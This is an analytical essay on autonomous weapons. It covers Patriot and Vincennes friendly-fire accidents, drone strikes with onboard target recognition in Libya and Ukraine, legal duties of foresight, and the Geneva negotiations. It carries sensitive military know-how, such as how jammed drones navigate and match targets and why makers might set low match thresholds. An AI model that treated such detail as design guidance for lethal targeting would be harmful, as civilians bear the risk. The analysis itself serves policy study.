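On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode the software fires as soon as it has a target and a ready launcher, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

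The commanders had combined the automatic mode with the standby setting to make the system safer. Each was easy to understand alone, but together they turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The published summary did not explain how the operators had confused an aircraft with a much faster missile. Even after 20 months, and with software that people could read, the public accounts disagreed about whether the officer meant to fire and what had appeared on the screens. Investigators need a record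 of what the sensors received, as well as the rules, to explain a particular decision.

### Two errors among 41,000 flights

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), judged Patriot's missile defence in the war "a substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused any damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Using Hawley's count of 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, one can calculate two very different error rates:

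wrong engagements per friendly sortie: 2 ÷ 41,000 = about 1 in 20,000

share of engagements that were wrong: 2 ÷ 11 = 18%

Both rates describe the same weapon. If the risk on each flight was the same as in the war, a tester who flew friendly aircraft past a battery 1,000 times would have had about a 95% chance of seeing no error. The Defense Science Board similarly noted that, with about 60 batteries and so many flights, batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

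The panel also found that the largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war. This resembles distribution shift, although the software was not trained on data, because the Army used it with a different mix of objects in the sky from the one engineers had designed it for. Hawley traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where the sky was more crowded and objects were harder to tell apart.

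People had foreseen this kind of accident. Before Patriot entered service in 1984, studies that Hawley took part in suggested that its automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software was "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. In 1992 he again urged the Army to be cautious with the automatic mode, without success. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, blames the way the Army bought the system. The manufacturer, Raytheon, left user feedback until development was almost finished, too late to change the basic design.

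Hawley could not have predicted which aircraft would be involved or on which night, but he knew what the rules were designed for and that the Army was using them for something else. Engineers could similarly compare a learned recogniser's training pictures with the place where an armed force plans to use it, but they could not tell from its weights which unfamiliar objects it would mistake for a target.

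Written software may also have misled the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to one reconstruction in *Machine Failing*, the ship's combat system automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing. When the crew asked for data on the old number, they would have received data on a descending aircraft, although the airliner was climbing. If this is correct, the software gave accurate data about the wrong aircraft and did not alert the crew that the number had changed.

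### The Kargu-2 in Libya

People often cite the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM, as the first autonomous weapon with learned recognition to have hunted people. The claim comes from the report that the UN Panel of Experts on Libya sent to the Security Council with its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the relevant paragraph, which concerns a March 2020 offensive near Tripoli in which forces supporting the UN-backed government were driving back Khalifa Haftar's troops. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating troops and their convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

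The word "or" leaves open which weapons carried out the attacks. The remark about programming means that the drones could attack without a link, but they may still have had one during the attacks. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

The role of learning is uncertain too. KPBS (2021) reports that a person can fly the Kargu-2 manually or let it operate autonomously, and that it "purports" to use machine learning. Even if a Kargu-2 did attack by itself, the paragraph does not show what it recognised, whether it used a neural network to do so, or whether it picked the right object. The paragraph is therefore not evidence that learned recognition either works or fails in war.

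### When jamming cuts the link

In Ukraine, both sides jam radio links and satellite navigation, so a pilot may lose control of a drone before it reaches its target. Software on the drone can take over some of the pilot's work, but the term "AI drone" may refer to quite different functions.

Some drones navigate with software that compares the camera's view of the ground with stored images to work out where the drone is. Irina Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that her company uses this method to make a final correction to a drone's course. She also says that a person should make the final decision to attack.

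Software also guides some drones over what soldiers call the "last mile". A pilot selects a target while the link to the drone still works, and the software then keeps the drone heading towards it. Because the pilot selected the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon system in the sense used here. If an operator instead sends the drone to an area and the software searches for something to attack, the drone meets the definition.

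One expert told UNN that the software steers the drone toward the object that most closely matches a stored image or short video. If the real target isn't there, something else will be the closest match, so the software needs a minimum match score, as the radar template matcher does. Designers of a cheap drone that cannot return have some reason to set this minimum low, since the drone will be lost even if it finds no target.

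Ukrainian experts disagree on how much the software already decides. One quoted by UNN says that drones can carry images of tanks and armoured vehicles and complete a task alone. Another says that AI cannot yet choose which vehicle to pursue. They may be describing different drones. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to pick their own targets when jamming stops a person from controlling them.

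The experts in UNN's article gave no success rate. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged a target from 10–20% to 70–80%. If this is roughly right, the military benefit is very large. But the estimate mainly shows how much it helps a drone to keep going after it loses its link. It does not measure how often software that searches for its own target picks the right object, and it does not come from a controlled trial.

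### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times investigation, gives the fullest public account of an attack by a drone with learned target selection. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small, mass-produced Russian drone, flew into Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. Russian operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station. According to Ukrainian military officials and drone experts, software on board then chose what to hit there, most likely the propane tanks.

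The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) gives reasons to think that no person guided the drone at the end of its flight. Investigators found cameras on it but no antennas for communicating with an operator. It flew in a group of about six drones, none of which transmitted radio signals. It carried a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer made by Nvidia. The data on board was not encrypted, so investigators could see the stored images of the terrain and the code that specified which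 types of object the drone had been trained to attack.

The list of target types is better evidence than the missing antenna or the Nvidia chip, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates has no use for such a list. The missing antenna suggests that nobody was steering by radio, but the drone might have been following a fixed route. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of the investigation, argues that a drone on a fixed route would not need an Nvidia chip. This argument is not conclusive, because the drone could have used the chip only to compare the ground with its stored images.

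Almost all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with the drone's owner. Kramer and his colleagues saw debris from two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were Jetson Orins. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. There is therefore independent confirmation of the hardware in similar drones, but not of the code or the software's choice of target on 6 July. The other outlets took their accounts of the strike from the same investigation, so their agreement adds little evidence.

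Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She called the Nvidia computer the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. This is more cautious than the article's headline, which says that AI guided the drone "entirely", even though people had chosen the gas station.

### What the list of target types explains

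The list shows what the drone's makers wanted it to find. If propane tanks are on it, the list also helps to explain why operators sent the drone to a gas station. But it gives only the labels the network can produce, like "person", "vehicle" and "animal" for the depot's sentry. It does not show what the network relies on to recognise a propane tank, what else in the city it might mistake for one, or which object, if any, the drone had selected when it hit the wall. Officials could say only that propane tanks were the likely target.

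If investigators recovered the trained network from an intact computer, they could learn more by running it on pictures of the gas station from many angles and seeing what it selected. If the network was frozen, the results would also help them predict what other drones with the same network file would do. To reconstruct the last seconds of this attack, they would still need the pictures from the drone's own camera.

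Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the drone was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If its makers did train it on simulated scenes, it may have recognised objects less reliably over a real city, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap.

### Recognition, navigation or the choice of site

The drone may have hit the wall because it was flying too low or off course, or because it correctly recognised a tank and steered straight towards it with a building in between. Neither would be a recognition error. The network may also have mistaken something on the building for a tank. Reports that the drone failed to clear the building fit a navigation or steering error better, but the public evidence does not rule out a recognition error. A drone without any learning, flying to fixed coordinates, could have hit the same wall.

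Better software would probably not have made the attack safe for civilians. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing autonomous drones on gas station pumps and propane tanks, as well as on military recruitment centres. Even if the drone had flown perfectly and hit the tanks, it would have set off an explosion at a gas station in a city. The people who chose the site created most of the danger, and the software's choice between a tank and a pump could have changed that danger only slightly.

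Kramer also reports the argument that weapons with AI can be safer than shells or unguided bombs, because they can make a decision before they strike. This helps only if the software can recognise a reason not to strike, such as people beside the target, and break off the attack. The officials described a list of things to attack, which would not by itself give the drone that ability.

According to Tom's Hardware, people in Zaporizhzhia have tried to disguise propane tanks from image recognition, and the city has put up about 240 miles of netting against drones. It is not known whether the disguises work. But the disguised tanks may look different from those in the drones' training pictures, so even a reliable error rate from before the summer could be out of date.

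### Claims about Ukrainian drones

On 10 June 2026, about four weeks before the Zaporizhzhia strike, a report appeared that Ukrainian forces had used ten "Terminator" drones to find and attack targets without human involvement. Areej recounts it in Homeland Security Newswire. The source, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said the drones had no communications link and relied on onboard AI. They reportedly killed Russian soldiers. Kokhanovskyy may well have known what happened, but developers have a commercial interest in showing that such drones work. Areej offers no independent confirmation and does not say how many drones hit a target or whether any attacked the wrong one.

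Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. It is unclear whether this was a separate event. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has also spoken of tests of a fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to Antena 3, he said the drones attacked fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians. Ukraine would have difficulty checking whether civilians died on territory it does not control.

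### What these weapons are known to learn

In all these cases, the learning that sources describe is used for recognition. None of these weapons is publicly known to use a policy trained by reinforcement learning, or to keep learning while in use. Areej writes in Homeland Security Newswire that neither the June claim nor the Zaporizhzhia strike involved a weapon adapting to battlefield data. Learned policies flew the X-62A and the Gripen in tests, with pilots on board.

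Armed forces keep such software secret, so a weapon in service could use a learned policy without outsiders knowing. Wreckage might not reveal this either. Even if investigators recovered a network that steered a drone, they could not normally tell from its weights whether its makers had trained it by reinforcement learning or on recordings of human pilots.

Continual learning would be of little use to a drone like the Molniya, which destroys itself on its only mission and has no antenna for sending back what it has learned. However, Antena 3 reports that Russian forces often fly reconnaissance drones that can film the strikes. Engineers could use this footage to retrain the network for the next batch of drones. Investigators who tested a network recovered in July therefore could not assume that a drone in October carried the same one.

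### Missing counts

After the Patriot accidents, the Defense Science Board could compare the errors with the number of flights and missile engagements, but the public accounts of autonomous drones contain no such numbers. Three known attacks in which software chose the wrong object would mean an error rate of 10% if there were 30 attacks in all, but 0.1% if there were 3,000. News reports are not enough to work out the rate, because journalists rarely report on a drone that hits an ammunition truck as planned or falls into a field. Even for 6 July, the accounts cover only one of about six drones.

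The missing cases could make the weapons seem more or less reliable than they are. Reporters can visit a bombed gas station in a Ukrainian city, but they can seldom check what a drone hit on the front line or in occupied Crimea, so they may miss errors as well as successes. Both sides also have reasons to publicise the other's mistakes and keep quiet about their own.

The army that fired the missile was an ally and helped the RAF's inquiry. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that the board could not have established the events so accurately without that help. The board had the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage, and witness statements from both countries. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia lack such help because the people who know how the Molniya's network was trained, and how often it failed in tests, are on the other side of the front line.

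## What law and policy ask of prediction and explanation

Before releasing an autonomous weapon, a commander has to judge what it will do, even if nobody has counted how often such weapons go wrong. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has no general rule that weapons must be predictable or explainable, but people can fulfil several of its duties only if they can foresee the effects of an attack. Legal texts and official positions are evidence of how much foresight commanders and weapon reviewers should have, but not of how closely anyone can predict what a real machine will do.

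### Duties that assume foresight

Customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning those that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) is one of the fullest accounts of how this and other rules apply to autonomous weapons.

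Commanders can also misuse a weapon that is lawful in itself. The ICRC gives the example of releasing a weapon against enemy troop carriers in a place where the commander should expect civilian vehicles to trigger it, which would be an indiscriminate attack. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage, so attackers must predict both. As precautions, they must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so attackers do not have to be certain.

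The user of an autonomous weapon makes these judgements without knowing what it will strike. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. In its view, commanders must ensure beforehand that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful wherever and whenever the weapon is active, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. Suppose enemy soldiers have taken over some civilian utility trucks, and a commander releases a weapon that targets trucks of that shape. Every such truck in the area may be carrying troops when the weapon is released, but twenty minutes later one may be carrying fleeing civilians. Partly for this reason, the ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

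Sari (2026), a legal scholar, divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law and singling out the actual person or object. Nobody can finish the last step until the weapon has found something, so Sari argues that users cannot fully meet the duty when they activate the weapon. If that is right, the weapon's recognition software carries out part of the verification, and its error rate where it is used bears on whether the duty has been met.

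Before fielding a new weapon, states that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, must also determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, under Article 36. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy. According to the ICRC, reviewers can assess a weapon only if they can understand, predict and explain its behaviour, and they must repeat the review if machine learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. If a network kept learning during an attack, they would have to repeat the review before the attack was over.

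### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons, but its wording of the ban varies slightly. The summary of its position paper applies the ban to weapons whose "functioning and effects" people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, while the chapter on indiscriminate weapons mentions only effects. The depot's guards could predict their sentry's reports for a year without knowing why it reported a truck. A weapon with a similar network might be lawful at that gate and in that weather if the ban concerns only effects, but illegal, however well it performed, if the ban also concerns functioning.

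The ICRC expects users to understand how the sensors work, the definition of the target profile and the possible effects, including errors, so that they can predict the effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". It does not expect them to interpret individual weights. A deep network could still make the target profile hard to understand, because its users can read only its list of labels, whereas users of a radar-seeking munition can say which stored signature it looks for.

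The ICRC's wording varies even more on machine learning. Its summary gives the example of machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after activation, which is continual learning. Its closing recommendations list weapons that "incorporate machine learning" among those likely to have unpredictable effects, without mentioning any change after activation. The narrower wording covers no weapon publicly known to be in use, while the broader wording covers every autonomous weapon with a frozen recognition network, including the Molniya that hit Zaporizhzhia, if the Ukrainian account is correct. Because the ICRC says only that such weapons are likely to be unpredictable, a weapon with a frozen network could presumably escape the ban if its users could foresee its effects. Treaty drafters would have to settle whether the ban covers frozen networks.

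Understanding how a weapon works can help people foresee problems in conditions they have not tested, which is a strong argument for asking for more than a good record. The ICRC compares autonomous weapons with guided munitions. Without a trial, a commander who knows that a bomb follows a laser spot can work out that smoke may defeat it, and one who knows that it follows satellite signals can expect trouble from false signals. The ICRC describes using a weapon whose output people cannot understand, predict or explain as "tantamount to blind firing".

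Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers found in *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021) that existing law does not regulate opaque AI directly, but that using a fully opaque system could still violate it, because the people responsible could not foresee or explain the system's behaviour well enough to fulfil their duties. This finding is limited to fully opaque systems. Engineers usually know which images they trained a network on and how it performed in tests, and the legal question is whether that knowledge is enough for a particular attack.

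A duty to explain would also help only if the explanations were good. In several experiments, people given explanations became more confident but not much better at predicting. Developers could meet a loosely worded duty by providing heat maps that don't help a commander foresee a failure.

### Existing law, testing and human judgement

The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* notes that no treaty deals comprehensively with autonomous weapons, so states have had to ask whether the existing rules are enough. Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) names Israel, Russia and the United States among the opponents of a binding instrument.

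The best argument against banning opaque software is that the ban on indiscriminate weapons already applies to every technology. If nobody can direct a weapon or limit its effects, it is illegal whether the cause is a neural network or a faulty fuse. If tests show that people can do both, a ban on opaque software would take away a lawful weapon and might leave commanders with a less accurate one. The United States argued in a 2018 working paper that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties. Russia made a similar claim in September 2026, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate saw no convincing case for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

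American policy requires people to predict much of how a weapon will behave. The January 2023 edition of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from an operator. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

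The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel". It does not specify how detailed the explanation must be, and the relevant personnel might be engineers rather than the operator. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Because the directive is a policy, it is also easier to change than a treaty, and a later administration can rewrite it entirely.

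The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, include one called "traceable", under which relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and its development, and others should be able to audit the methods and data sources. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, include "Explainability and Traceability", which commits the allies to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through review methods and procedures. An ally could probably satisfy much of this with records of training data and tests, without being able to say why a network mistook a particular truck for a tank. DARPA's researchers used "explainable" in a more demanding sense.

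China has proposed a narrow ban of its own. In a 2022 working paper, it listed five basic features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: lethality, no human control at any point in the task, no way to stop it, indiscriminate effects, and learning from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would cover hardly anything an armed force would want to build.

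### Soldiers who cannot explain themselves

Some people accept that commanders must be able to predict a weapon's effects but see no legal need to explain why it behaves as it does, because the rules concern directing and limiting attacks. No army requires a rifleman to explain how his brain recognised a tank. Nathan Wood's argument that explanations mainly help designers supports this view. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2018, about AI in general, that people tend to expect more transparency from machines than from one another.

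Psychologists have good evidence that people misjudge their own reasons. In a 1977 article, Nisbett and Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. A soldier who says he fired because he saw a rifle could be just as wrong about why he fired.

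Courts consider people's reasons for acting. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg considered whether General Lothar Rendulic had committed a crime by laying waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 to slow a Soviet advance that he wrongly expected. The effects alone gave the judges little reason to acquit him, but they acquitted him on that charge because, on the information he had, he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was necessary.

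The judges examined the general's reasons for giving the order and did not need to know how his explosives worked. By the same logic, the person who releases an autonomous weapon should be able to give reasons for expecting lawful effects. Good reasons might include test results from similar conditions, a short flight and an area without civilians. That person would need to explain how the network works internally only if the other evidence left a gap that the explanation could fill.

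The comparison with soldiers is weaker when many face the same situation, because weapons running the same network can all make the same mistake. Suppose 100 soldiers see the same unfamiliar gesture, and each independently has a 1% chance of misreading it. On average one soldier gets it wrong, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. A hundred weapons with the same frozen network may have the same average error rate, but if they receive nearly the same picture, they may all misread the same one gesture in every hundred. Real soldiers share training and orders, so their errors are not fully independent, and the real contrast is less extreme than in this example.

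Commanders know from a lifetime's experience what confuses or frightens people, but a network may fail because of something that would not trouble a person, such as gravel. A soldier can notice that a situation makes no sense and ask for orders. He also has legal duties, and a court can punish him for breaking them. After an incident, however, investigators can rerun a frozen network on thousands of altered pictures, which they cannot do with a soldier's memory. It is unreasonable to demand a complete explanation of a machine's behaviour when no human could give one of their own, but a commander's reasons for trusting a new soldier do not apply to a network.

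### One strike, the average or the worst case

People who disagree about whether a weapon is "predictable" often mean different things by the word. Predicting a single action would mean knowing which object the weapon will hit, where and when. Users of autonomous weapons generally cannot do this, and even the ICRC does not require them to, since it would allow some of these weapons under strict limits.

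Test results mostly describe the average effect. A weapon that picks the right object in 98% of its strikes will pick a wrong one about ten times in 500. A planner might accept that figure for a whole campaign, but the rules apply to each attack. If a commander knows that the errors happen mainly in fog, she cannot use the average to justify an attack in fog.

When the ICRC writes of any and all possible strikes, it is concerned with the worst that the weapon might do. Taken literally, this standard would rule out every weapon, because any bomb can malfunction. The ICRC avoids that result by referring to foreseeable changes and a reasonable degree of certainty, but it doesn't say what number counts as "reasonable". That number greatly affects how much testing is needed. By the rule of three, reviewers need a hundred times as many failure-free trials to support a claim that a weapon fails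 at most once in 10,000 trials as they need for once in 100.

### Limits in place of understanding

Strict limits on place, time and type of target can sometimes make an opaque weapon's worst case acceptable. Suppose a commander releases a weapon for 40 minutes over a stretch of open sea that contains three enemy warships and no other vessels. If the recognition network makes a mistake, the weapon hits a different warship or the water. The commander does not need to know how the network recognises a warship, but she must still consider what happens if one of the three surrenders.

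She does need to know that no other ship can arrive in time. At 20 knots a ship covers about 25 kilometres in 40 minutes, so she has to check the sea that far around the area. For a ten-hour mission she would have to check about 370 kilometres around it, and she could hardly be sure that no ship would arrive. A short time limit therefore removes much of the need she might otherwise have for an explanation of the system's behaviour.

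Engineers can enforce limits on where and when the weapon operates without understanding its network, because run-time assurance can help keep the weapon inside a boundary and a timer can switch it off. But the recognition network itself has to apply any limit on the type of target. This hardly mattered at sea, where every object in the area was a warship. In a town with 30 tanks and 3,000 cars, the safety of the people in the cars depends largely on the network. Limiting the weapon to one strike would ensure that it hits at most one car, but would not make hitting that car lawful.

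Many cases fall between the empty sea and the crowded town. In these cases, limits can also help by confining a weapon to conditions like those in its tests, which makes the measured error rate a better guide to how often it will fail in use. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot understand and predict, and limits on all the others. The example of the sea suggests that such a ban would sometimes add little if the limits were tight enough. The ICRC could reply that armed forces do not always keep to such limits. It reports a recent trend towards loosening the constraints on where, and against what, they use autonomous weapons. The US Army likewise used Patriot's automatic mode in airspace very different from what its designers had in mind.

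### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States negotiating in Geneva have focused mostly on weapons' effects. The expert group on lethal autonomous weapons meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. By 18 December 2025, the group had provisionally agreed in its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) to prohibit the use of such weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. The draft also calls for tests, realistic simulations and training to help people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations.

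That draft does not contain the words "predict" or "explain", and its requirement for understanding became slightly weaker at the group's final session. In the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure. His revised text therefore required only that people can understand the matters in question, not that they do. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) confirms that the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

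States also disagree about what the adopted text means. According to the UN transcript of the meeting, Türkiye declared shortly before the adoption that the text creates no new legal obligations and that its references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft a strong and sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, but wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

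The treaty's parties considered the report at a review conference that ran from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Decisions need consensus, so one objection can block them. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

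The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. They could recommend a binding protocol, which would apply only to the states that chose to join it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, Anews reports. It also pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that existing humanitarian law still applies in the meantime. States interpret for themselves how much foresight that law requires.
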